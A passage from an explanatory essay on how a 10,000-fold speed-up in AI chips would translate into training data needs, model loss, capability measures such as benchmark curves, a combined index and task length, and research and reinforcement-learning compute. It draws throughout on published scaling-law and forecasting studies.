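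This changes the advice on how to spend extra compute. Muennighoff's team recommended smaller models and more epochs, while Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer epochs when compute is plentiful. Lovelace's team tested both rules with 500 million distinct tokens and 2e19 FLOP. Their rule gave a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three epochs, and its final loss was 0.09 lower than that of the 950-million-parameter model trained for seven epochs under Muennighoff's rule. They attribute the disagreement to the constants in Muennighoff's analysis, which came from the *Chinchilla* runs and fitted his team's own single-epoch runs poorly.

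*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) differs again. It concludes that a fixed amount of text has a best model size, and that a larger model does worse even with unlimited compute. This follows from the overfitting term in its formula, c × N^γ/D^δ, where N is model size and D counts only distinct tokens. If this applied to the running example, part of the speed-up would be useless for training a single model on a fixed body of text.

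Bryant and Liu compared their formula with five others on nine sets of training runs, testing whether it could predict runs with more compute or more data than those it was fitted to. It had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests. One of the two exceptions was predicting higher-compute runs in their own language experiment, where Muennighoff's formula did considerably better. They also warn that the constants depend on how developers train the models, and Kim's team showed that this effect can be large.

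### Learning more from the same text

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model can get if text is scarce and compute is unlimited. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. The standard approach reached a loss of 3.75 with the best model size and number of epochs they could find.

Their first change was to weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and so makes a model less likely to memorise its text. The largest models worked best with about 30 times the usual weight decay. With that setting, larger models kept getting better, and the loss fell towards a projected limit of 3.43. This suggests that the best model size in Bryant and Liu's formula may depend on the training settings as much as on the text. Lovelace and colleagues also found that strong weight decay reduced the penalty for repetition by about 70%, although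 it made training on entirely new text slightly worse.

The second change was to train several models separately and average their predictions. Such an ensemble can predict better than one large model because each model learns somewhat different things from the same text. Kim and colleagues projected that an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models would reach a loss of 3.17. The standard approach would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as the standard approach would with 3.75 times as much text.

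That ensemble is a small-scale version of the running example. If each of its five models made 16 passes through the text, as the team's rule for ensembles implies, together they used about 1.3e20 FLOP. A model sized to match the text would have only 10 million parameters, and the ensemble used about 11,000 times the compute that C = 6ND gives for training such a model on one pass. So compute on this scale can partly replace text, provided the developer doesn't spend it all on one larger model. However, part of the gain comes from a change in training method, and strictly speaking the running example holds algorithms fixed.

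Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member has to process every token. To reduce this compute, Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text and trained a single model on a mixture of that text and the original. This procedure, called distillation, produced a model one-eighth the total size of the ensemble that kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

The results held for datasets of up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted curves suggest that the advantage wouldn't shrink with more text. But the baseline run uses about 25,000 times as much text as the largest of these experiments. If a roughly fivefold gain held at that scale, the 300 trillion tokens of public text would be as useful as about 1,550 trillion, still well under half of what the running example needs.

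Other methods may add to this. Xu and colleagues trained on copies of the text with random tokens hidden, which had the same effect as having about 1.3 times as much text, on top of the gain from strong weight decay. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a tenfold gain from an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens. These gains can't simply be multiplied together, because the methods' effects partly overlap.

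### Text written by models

A developer could use faster chips to supplement human writing with text generated by a model. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the 2-trillion-parameter baseline model could generate 4,080 trillion tokens for about 1.7e28 FLOP. This would take nine years on the original chips, assuming they worked as efficiently as in training, and eight hours on chips 10,000 times faster. A developer in the running example could therefore easily produce enough tokens, but a model might not learn anything useful from them.

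Several experiments from 2026 suggest that it can. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model with 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens of web text mixed with rewritten versions of that text. With simple rewriting, the model did as well as if it had trained on 1.48 times as much real text, and the best variant raised this to 1.80 times. The experiment measured loss on ordinary web text, so the gains weren't limited to predicting rewritten text.

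*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports a larger gain. Its method generates new text from a limited collection of human text to help the model learn that collection more thoroughly. In a test with a 400-million-parameter model and a tenth of the matching data, the method was worth 5.2 times as many tokens as simple repetition. With models of 1.1 and 2 billion parameters, it did better than the same amount of new human text.

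These are still small models, and even large collections of generated text are far smaller than the running example needs. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared ways of rewriting web pages and used the best one to produce a dataset of 486 billion tokens. The running example would need about 8,400 datasets of that size.

Rewriting also can't supply facts that both the original text and the generating model lack. Training repeatedly on a model's own output can make later models worse. They lose the rarer features of human writing and become more uniform, a problem known as model collapse. Mixing generated text with real text reduces the danger. Kim and colleagues trained a new model on such a mixture, and it clearly outperformed the same-sized model that had produced the generated text.

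Generated text has to be better than what the existing model would normally write if it is to train a better model. Epoch AI sketched one way to do this. A model that reasons step by step uses about ten times as much compute per answer, and its answers can match those of a model trained with ten times the compute. A developer could therefore have an existing model write better text by reasoning step by step, then use that text to train a model with ten times the compute.

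If the new model has N parameters, the old one, trained with a tenth of the compute, has about N/3.2. Generating each token of text takes 2 × N/3.2 × 10, or about 6N, FLOP, and training on it takes another 6N. Generating the text therefore roughly doubles the compute needed.

The running example would take four such steps, each with a model trained on ten times the compute of the last. Most of the compute for these steps would go to the final one, leaving about 2.2e30 FLOP to train the last model, 4,500 times the baseline. By the published loss formula, that would still remove 71% of the reducible loss, compared with 74% if human text were available. This is the best case for using faster hardware to generate training data. It assumes that step-by-step reasoning improves every kind of text as much as it improves answers to problems, and that the gain lasts through all four rounds. Epoch AI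 called the idea very speculative and left generated text out of its estimate of the data supply.

### Answers that can be checked

Generated data is most promising where a computer can check whether it is correct. A developer can have a model attempt a programming task thousands of times, run each program and keep those that pass the tests. The same approach works for mathematics with checkable answers. The attempts that pass become training data that no human had to write, and they can be better than the model's usual output because the failed attempts have been removed.

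DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, with the rules determining who won. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, used about 100 times as much compute to generate games as to train on them, according to Epoch AI. For such tasks, faster chips increase the supply of data. The same is true of reinforcement learning more generally, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts.

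The supply of tasks is harder to expand than the supply of attempts. A model learns little from problems that it always solves or never solves, so developers have to keep finding harder ones that it can sometimes solve. In board games, the opponent improves along with the player, so the difficulty rises automatically. Elsewhere, people often have to write the tasks and the tests, and willdepue reports that developers are already running short of hard ones. The essay puts spending on outside suppliers of training data at about $7 billion a year and projects that total spending will exceed $100 billion a year by 2030.

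Many subjects also lack a quick and reliable check. A program can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that a legal argument will persuade a judge or that a drug will work. Models can grade such answers, and Epoch AI notes that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. But a grader that makes mistakes will accept more wrong answers as the number of attempts grows, so quality may level off however much compute the developer adds. Nobody has published a measurement of how many of the 4 quadrillion tokens in the running example could be replaced by checked answers.

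### What "matching data" should specify

When a projection includes the phrase "with matching data", it is worth asking whose data it is, how many tokens it contains and how good they are.

The number of tokens is the easiest part of a projection to check. The formula √(20C/6) gives the tokens required, where C is training compute in FLOP. A result far above 300 trillion exceeds the central estimate for public text, which already allows for repetition. If the projection counts repeated tokens, it should give the numbers of distinct tokens and epochs separately.

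Ownership matters because a developer can't use a quadrillion tokens of private messages without obtaining them. If models will generate the data, anyone making the projection should specify which model generates it, what checks the output and how much of the compute this uses.

The loss formula applies only if the new data is similar in quality to the data in the original experiments. A projection that relies on lightly filtered web pages, video or generated text therefore needs evidence that a token from that source is as useful for training as one of the original tokens. In the running example, public text can supply about 300 trillion of the 4,080 trillion tokens, or 7%.

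## From lower loss to what a model can do

With matching data, the larger model in the running example has a predicted loss of 1.71, compared with 1.78 for the baseline. The improvement is smaller if the developer has only public text. In either case, nobody can tell from the loss whether the larger model could run an engineering project or find the mistake in a proof.

One reason is that loss is an average over a particular test text. Magic, a startup developing coding agents, used a single recipe to train models at four levels of compute, from about 1e21 to 1e24 FLOP. According to *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), this thousandfold increase lowered the loss by 21% on private code, 27% on research papers and 34% on worked mathematics. A forecaster who knew one of these figures could not have worked out the others, let alone which problems the models would solve.

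Models with almost the same loss can also differ greatly in ability. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and reason through problems. OpenAI's published losses describe its models after pre-training alone. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was hardly better by this measure than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Nearly all the progress between them came from post-training, which the pre-training loss doesn't capture.

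Forecasters therefore look for a direct relationship between compute and some measure of ability, then extrapolate from it. Their measures have included test scores, a combined index, the length of tasks and comparisons with human professionals.

### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks. As compute increases, scores usually stay near the bottom while models are too weak, then rise quickly over a certain range, then level off near the top, forming an S-shaped curve.

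Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted such curves to about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. For each level of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models fall below, which shows roughly what a good developer can achieve after post-training. Their formula is

score = y₀ + L × σ(a + b × log₁₀C), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

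Here y₀ is the lowest score, L is the height of the rise, and a and b set its position and steepness. At 1e24 FLOP, the fitted curves give 83% on an instruction-following test, 54% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

To test whether the curves would last, the team divided models by date into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted curves to each period and tested them on the next. For four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the line stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, newer models scored above the line more often than intended. Across all six benchmarks, the curves missed the intended share by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute, so knowing the compute helped only moderately. The test covered only levels of compute that occurred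 in both periods. It supports predictions a few months ahead but provides little evidence about models larger than any yet trained.

Such a curve can quickly become outdated, as in mathematics. The team estimates that the best score for a 13-billion-parameter model on the hard mathematics problems rose from 3% to 94% between the start and end of its data. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of this may reflect longer training, because the comparison fixes the model's size but not its compute.

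This method gives almost no answer for the running example. The baseline run already uses 500 times the 1e24 FLOP quoted above. Four more orders of magnitude of compute would put the model near the top of each curve, where a score mainly shows that the test has become too easy.

### A combined index

One way around this problem is to join easy and hard benchmarks on a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and chose the numbers that best fit

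score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that were tested on both benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of the capability scores as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

To isolate the effect of compute, Ho and colleagues looked within three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation had four sizes trained by the same methods. On average, capability rose 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of compute rose by one. For a 10,000-fold increase, the gain is

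0.168 × ln(10,000) = 1.55 units

The slopes for the three generations ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, which implies a capability gain of 1.1 to 1.8 units. The central estimate of 1.55 units would take Grok 4, the baseline model, from 2.51 to 4.06. That gain is about one and a half times the difference between GPT-4 (1.60) and GPT-5 (2.65).

That is a modest gain from 23 years of ordinary progress in chips. The best models have been improving by 0.55 units a year, so it equals 2.8 years of recent progress. Epoch AI puts the recent pace at 14 points a year on its rescaled index, so 2.8 years is about 39 points. OpenAI's o3, which matched Grok 4 on the original scale, has 147 points. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, so developers gained about half of those 39 points in 17 months. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI has since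 changed the index's statistical method, a change listed in its *Our latest work*.

The same gain can look large or small on an individual test. On a benchmark with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, Grok 4's score would rise from 92% to 98% under the formula. If the difficulty were 4.06, the score would rise from 17% to 50%.

The slope is the weakest part of this projection. It comes from only 12 models, and the largest used about 4e25 FLOP, so applying it at 5e30 FLOP means extrapolating by five orders of magnitude. A single number also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that tests understanding of images.

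### How long a task the model can finish

The research group METR measures how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* (2025) plotted these lengths against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Task length rose in proportion to compute to the power 0.694, so ten times the compute went with tasks five times as long. Four tenfold increases in compute would make the tasks about 600 times as long.

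The "kind of" in the title matters because newer models use better methods as well as more compute, and the data are not enough to separate the two effects. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B, for example, used about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but could finish much longer tasks. Task length correlated more closely with release date than with compute. A second fit, to GPT models only, gave a 3.2-fold increase in task length for each tenfold increase in compute, or about 110-fold over four orders of magnitude, but it used only four data points.

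Ho and colleagues offer another route. They found that their capability scores predict METR's task lengths fairly well, through the formula

task length in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

This gives 1.8 hours for Grok 4. A gain of 1.55 units multiplies task length by about 300, to 540 hours, or nearly 14 40-hour working weeks. The factor ranges from 60 to 900 across the slopes from the Llama models.

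This calculation holds methods fixed when converting compute to capability, but less strictly when converting capability to task length. Ho and colleagues fitted the second relationship to models that differ in their methods, including how much they reason before answering. A larger model without better reasoning training might improve more on knowledge tests than on long tasks.

### Comparison with human professionals

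Greenblatt estimates, in work published by Redwood Research, that each tenfold increase in effective compute moves a model up by about 1.2 standard deviations relative to the people in a profession. He pairs this gain with three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast. Four tenfold increases would add 4.8 standard deviations of quality. If ability is normally distributed, that would take a model from the middle of a profession of 2 million people to about the level of its best person.

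He started by comparing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams both had taken, converting their percentiles into standard deviations. GPT-4 led by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.2 on the law school admission test and 1.9 on a calculus exam, and its average lead across five results was 1.2. He judged that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, so the gain was about 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute.

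The figure was similar for OpenAI's reasoning models, which gained about one standard deviation in competitive programming and mathematics from o1-preview to o1, and again from o1 to o3. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt thought the earlier increase was probably similar. Two rougher comparisons suggest larger gains per tenfold increase: 2 to 6 standard deviations based on the correlation between brain size and IQ, and 2 to 4 based on the Go program AlphaGo Zero.

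Greenblatt describes the result as a bit above one, "with huge error bars". He estimated the spread of ability within professions from the spread among test-takers, and exams are a doubtful guide to professional work. The gains of o1 and o3 also came largely from reinforcement learning, so they may not apply to a larger pre-training run.

Greenblatt also considered a simpler rule, in which every tenfold increase improves a model's rank in a profession 20-fold. The two rules give very different results near the top. Suppose a model starts two standard deviations above the middle of the same profession, at about rank 50,000. After four tenfold increases, it would be as good as the best person from about three Earths under the ranking rule, and the best from about 100,000 Earths under the standard-deviation rule. Greenblatt suspects that the ranking rule predicts progress that is too slow beyond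 the human range, while the standard-deviation rule may predict progress that is too fast among the top humans.

### How far the answers diverge

The table applies each conversion to the same 10,000-fold increase. The task lengths all start from 1.8 hours.

| Conversion | Projected gain | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark curves (Zhang and colleagues) | Scores near the top | Existing tests no longer measure the difference |
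| Combined index (Ho and colleagues) | 1.5 units (1.1 to 1.8) | About 1.5 times the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
| Index converted to task length | 300× (60× to 900×) | Tasks of 14 working weeks (3 to 40) |
| Compute to task length, all models | 600× | Tasks of 27 working weeks |
| Compute to task length, GPT models only | 110× | Tasks of 5 working weeks |
| Professional ability (Redwood Research) | 4.8 standard deviations | From the middle of a large profession to its best member |

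Some of the divergence comes from the choice of units. The 1.5 units and the 300-fold increase in task length are the same projection, but the second sounds much larger. The disagreement within a single unit is more serious. Estimates of the increase in task length range from 60-fold to 900-fold, which means tasks that take from about three weeks to most of a year.

These figures also assume enough training data to match the extra compute. If the developer has only public text, the run is equivalent to a 300-fold or 1,600-fold speed-up with matching data. The gain on the index then falls to between 1.0 and 1.2 units, and the tasks the model can do become only 34 to 97 times as long. The shortage of text removes about a fifth to two fifths of the gain on the index and at least two thirds of the gain in task length.

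### Do abilities appear suddenly?

These conversions would be less useful if important abilities appeared without warning. Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it almost completely and larger ones have it. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* quotes OpenAI as saying "with every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities." The Delphi models recently showed such a jump, solving almost no school mathematics problems below 1e22 FLOP.

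Sceptics reply that the jump often comes from how people score the test. Suppose each problem has ten steps and a model must get all of them right. If its accuracy on each step is 60%, it solves 0.6% of the problems. At 80% it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%. Steady improvement on the steps looks like a sudden jump in ability when the test counts only complete solutions.

Recent work partly supports both sides. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which benchmark accuracy follows simple power laws as long as the training method stays the same, and others in which real models break such trends. Their own results suggest that post-training makes the trends more regular. With only pre-training, larger models often scored worse than smaller ones, but the best scores after post-training rose consistently with compute.

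An ability can surprise forecasters even if the underlying improvement is smooth. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. A forecaster who sees only zeros can't tell whether the steep rise in scores is one order of magnitude away or six.

### Two earlier increases of 10,000-fold

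History provides a partial check. Training compute grew 10,000-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and Epoch AI reports 10,000-fold growth among the five largest models since 2020. These are not two independent tests, because much of the growth before GPT-4 is counted in both.

Both brought enormous gains. During the growth since 2020, models advanced from GPT-3 to systems that can work on a software project for hours. If compute had caused all of this progress, another 10,000-fold increase might bring a change of similar size.

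But better algorithms, cleaner data and post-training also contributed over the same period. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores far higher than GPT-3 on the MMLU exam questions, despite using about as much training compute. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 also beat older models trained with equal compute.

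Since late 2024, models have also learned to reason at length before answering, which uses more compute for each answer. Epoch AI's index rose 6 points a year for models without this ability and has risen 14 points a year since models gained it. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o. GPT-4o scores 1.77 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' capability scale. By their estimate of how capability rises with training compute, a developer would need about 190 times the training compute to get the same gain from scale alone.

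These figures suggest that growth in compute accounts for roughly half of the best models' gains. Fivefold annual growth in compute should add 0.168 × ln(5), or 0.27 units a year, while the best models have gained 0.55 units a year. A sudden 10,000-fold hardware improvement would therefore produce about half of the progress made since 2020, though the slope is so uncertain that the share could be larger or smaller.

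### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute is needed each year to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues found that improved methods would add about 0.3 units of capability a year even if compute stayed constant, equivalent to a sixfold reduction in the compute required. This estimate also depends on the slope used, and the reduction is 20-fold with the slope from the Llama 3.1 models and fourfold with the one from Llama 2.

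Other estimates vary just as much. Epoch AI's essay lists central estimates from 3-fold to 20-fold a year, and its author's guess is 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year, based on how quickly later models match a given capability with less compute. A commenter on the post objected that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison.

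Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three estimates of around three- or fourfold a year and argues that they measure different things. Two concern the cost of training models, and the third concerns the cost of running them.

Much of the progress may come from better data rather than from algorithms in the ordinary sense. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At 1e19 FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and the newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Using both reduced it about 15-fold, well short of the 44-fold expected if the two gains multiplied. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text too. The public collections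 were also mostly selections from the same web archive, which developers can't keep filtering indefinitely.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) raised a more basic difficulty. It compared modern Transformers with LSTMs, the type of network that earlier language models used, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. Reaching a fairly high loss took the LSTM 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, but reaching a lower loss took 29 times as much.

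They then extended these trends to 1.3e22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The switch to Transformers contributed 352-fold, and replacing Kaplan's division of compute between parameters and tokens with *Chinchilla*'s contributed a further 3.7-fold. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. At small scales, the team could find a gain of less than 100-fold from all sources combined.

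This complicates the idea of effective compute, which treats a better algorithm as multiplying the developer's compute by a fixed number. If the multiplier grows with compute, part of the progress that earlier studies attributed to new ideas came from running a few old ideas on more chips. Faster hardware would then account for more of past progress than the half calculated above.

The size of the gain also depends on which model is the baseline. By the team's extrapolation, a modern mixture-of-experts model trained with ever more compute gains 63% a year in efficiency over an LSTM. Its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold. If the developer in the running example stopped inventing algorithms, their efficiency advantage over an LSTM would keep growing, but that would not help them beat a rival who also used Transformers.

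The evidence for these large multipliers is thin. The largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and more careful tuning might have improved the LSTMs. Effective compute also depends on what the model has to predict, even at a single scale. To match DeepSeek's V4 Pro, Magic's recipe needed 48 times less compute on private code but 127 times less on mathematics.

### What larger pre-training runs have shown

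The most useful evidence for the running example would come from a model whose developer greatly increased pre-training and changed little else. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the best-known model that comes close. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, put its pre-training compute at ten times GPT-4's. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* cautions that estimates of this size rest on guesses that the model had about five times the parameters and twice the data.

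OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) described broader knowledge, more natural conversation and probably fewer false statements, but many users were disappointed. Karpathy found the improvement hard to identify, though he recalled having the same trouble finding clear examples where GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5.

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* examined the disappointment with GPT-4.5 by comparing the model's benchmark scores with a trend from eight text-only Llama 3 models. Meta had released these within eight months in 2024, so their methods were similar, but their compute varied widely. The paper extended the relationship between their compute and scores to predict how a model with ten times GPT-4's compute would perform, and GPT-4.5 matched or exceeded the prediction.

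Ho and colleagues' scores help explain how both reactions could be reasonable. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, which is 0.49 above GPT-4. Based on their slope, ten times the compute should add 0.39, so GPT-4.5 improved at least as much as expected from the larger run. But nearly two years had passed, and better methods should have added almost 0.6 more. People who expected both gains got about half the improvement they expected. o1-mini, a small reasoning model released five months earlier, had already reached 2.16.

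OpenAI then changed direction. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that extra compute improved models more in post-training, where developers had previously used only about a hundredth as much as in pre-training. This made GPT-4.5 look like a dead end for a while, although it showed only that extra compute was more useful in post-training at the time.

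Evidence from 2026 suggests that pre-training is still improving models. In OpenAI's figures, loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, had dropped a long way by GPT-6.2, and is lower still for an unreleased model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes this as confirmation from a company that usually keeps such data private. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits its test text is small, that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, and that a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may have affected the comparison. The figures also don't separate the effect of larger runs from that of better data and methods.

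The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, whose abilities jumped well above the previous trend in 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation that human researchers had made important advances, and suggests that the company probably also increased training compute.

Magic's four runs come closer to isolating the effect of compute because they used the same recipe. On mathematics, the first two tenfold increases in compute each lowered the loss by about 0.12 bits per byte, and the third lowered it by 0.06. On code, the reductions were 0.024, 0.020 and 0.008. The smaller final step may mean that returns are diminishing, or that something about the largest run was less than ideal. That run used about 1e24 FLOP. The baseline in the running example uses 500 times as much training compute, and the projected model uses 5 million times as much.

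## What else a speed-up would change: experiments, reinforcement learning and use

The projection so far puts the whole speed-up into pre-training one larger model. Developers also use chips to test ideas, train models by trial and error, and serve customers. Faster chips would help with all of these, so this projection can understate the effect. It can also overstate it, because the larger model may cost too much to use and some of the other work is limited by things besides chips.

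### Where research compute goes

The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, takes up a small part of its research computing budget. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share for three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, 9.6% of it on final runs. The share was 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models.

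For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu converted the estimated FLOP of each final run into dollars, assuming a working speed for the chips and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The MiniMax figure is the weakest, because about 40% of the company's final-run total comes from a single video model whose estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. The shares also measure spending, and experiments' share of the FLOP is probably somewhat smaller, because jobs fail and chips sit idle between them, leaving the chips less busy than in final runs.

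Suppose the developer in the running example also uses a tenth of its research compute for the final run. That run takes 5e26 FLOP, which leaves 4.5e27 FLOP for other research, enough for nine more runs of the same size. Chips 10,000 times faster would raise the compute for other research to 4.5e31 FLOP, enough for 90,000 runs the size of the baseline.

The compute available for experiments would still be enough for only nine runs of 5e30 FLOP, the size of the new final run. Ideas that work in small models don't always work in large ones, and the advantage of some methods grows with scale, as the comparison of Transformers with LSTMs showed. The developer could therefore search very thoroughly for ways to improve a model like Grok 4, but would know much less about whether those methods would improve a model 100 times larger.

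### Is research short of compute or of ideas?

People would also have to think of the ninety thousand experiments and make sense of the results. Whether this would slow the developer depends on how far compute can replace labour. If the two are good substitutes, a laboratory with plenty of compute can manage with little labour, but if they are complements, the scarcer one limits progress.

Researchers usually discuss the opposite case, in which AI systems supply almost unlimited labour but the number of chips stays fixed. Those who expect rapid progress there argue that more thought can reduce the need for experiments, because AI systems could choose them better and run them at a smaller scale. Sceptics reply that someone eventually has to test the ideas in large, expensive runs.

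Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff, which is the percentage by which companies raise their ratio of compute to staff when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. A value above 1 means the two are substitutes, and a value of 0 means neither can replace the other. The estimate was 2.58, but it fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0, when they measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run.

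Both results come from the same compute purchases. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, as would be expected if compute could replace labour. But the largest models grew faster than compute got cheaper, so each full-sized experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that their researchers couldn't do without them.

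The data are too poor to show which version is right. They comprise only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's estimate for the same company and year puts the compute used for other research at about nine times that used for final runs. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

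A third formula gives an intermediate answer. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model of Ryan Greenblatt's in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

The table shows what each version implies if research compute grows 10,000-fold and the staff stays the same. The first row assumes that compute and labour start with equal weight.

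| Assumption | Increase in the pace of research |
|---|---|
| Good substitutes (elasticity 2.58) | about 3,200-fold |
| Greenblatt's formula | 63-fold |
| No substitution (elasticity 0) | none |

Even the middle figure is hard to believe. By one measure in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. At 63 times the pace, those seven years of work would take about six weeks, and the same researchers would have to absorb all the results in that time. The formula may describe a doubling of compute reasonably well but fail for a 10,000-fold increase.

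The pace would probably also fall as the easier improvements ran out. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep improving at the same rate. A hardware speed-up would therefore bring a burst of algorithmic progress, but the estimates differ too much for us to know how large it would be.

### Reinforcement learning

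In pre-training, a model learns from every token, but in reinforcement learning it can generate many thousands of tokens in a single attempt at a task and receive only one score at the end.

Toby Ord estimated in 2025 that a million times more reinforcement learning brings about the same gain as 100 times more pre-training. He calculated that developers had already increased reinforcement learning roughly a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training, because they started from almost nothing. The next million-fold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million.

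Chips 10,000 times faster would supply four of those six orders of magnitude at no extra cost. By Ord's rates, that is equivalent to a 22-fold increase in pre-training. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, it would add about 0.5 units, or roughly one year of recent progress. The same speed-up would add 1.55 units if it went into pre-training with matching data. The gain from reinforcement learning would require many more tasks, but not thousands of trillions of tokens of new text.

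Ord compares reinforcement learning with inference by estimating how many more tokens an older model would need to match a newer one. His critics argue that no single exchange rate between the two can cover both easy and hard tasks. In METR's tests, GPT-4o levels off at tasks that take people about ten minutes, however many tokens it uses, while GPT-5 can manage tasks that take them more than two hours. Extra tokens can make up for the older model's weaker training on short tasks, but no practical number would be enough on long ones, so the exchange rate greatly understates the value of better training for those tasks.

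OpenAI's results also look better than Ord's rates suggest. By his figures, doing ten times as much reinforcement learning helps about as much as doubling pre-training, which should add 0.4 standard deviations on Greenblatt's scale. Greenblatt's estimate for OpenAI's reasoning models was more than twice that. However, that estimate came from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and OpenAI's methods were probably improving too.

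Progress sped up once models learned to reason, but Epoch AI points out that developers expanded reinforcement learning, lengthened their models' reasoning and used more inference compute within the same few months, so the overall trend doesn't show how much each contributed. One of Epoch's four measures, based on a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

### Waiting for the environment

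Reinforcement learning already uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assume that it reaches 5% to 20% of peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pre-training, and use even lower figures in an appendix. Much of the work is inference, which tends to leave chips underused. The chips may also have to wait for the environment, the software or physical setting in which the model acts.

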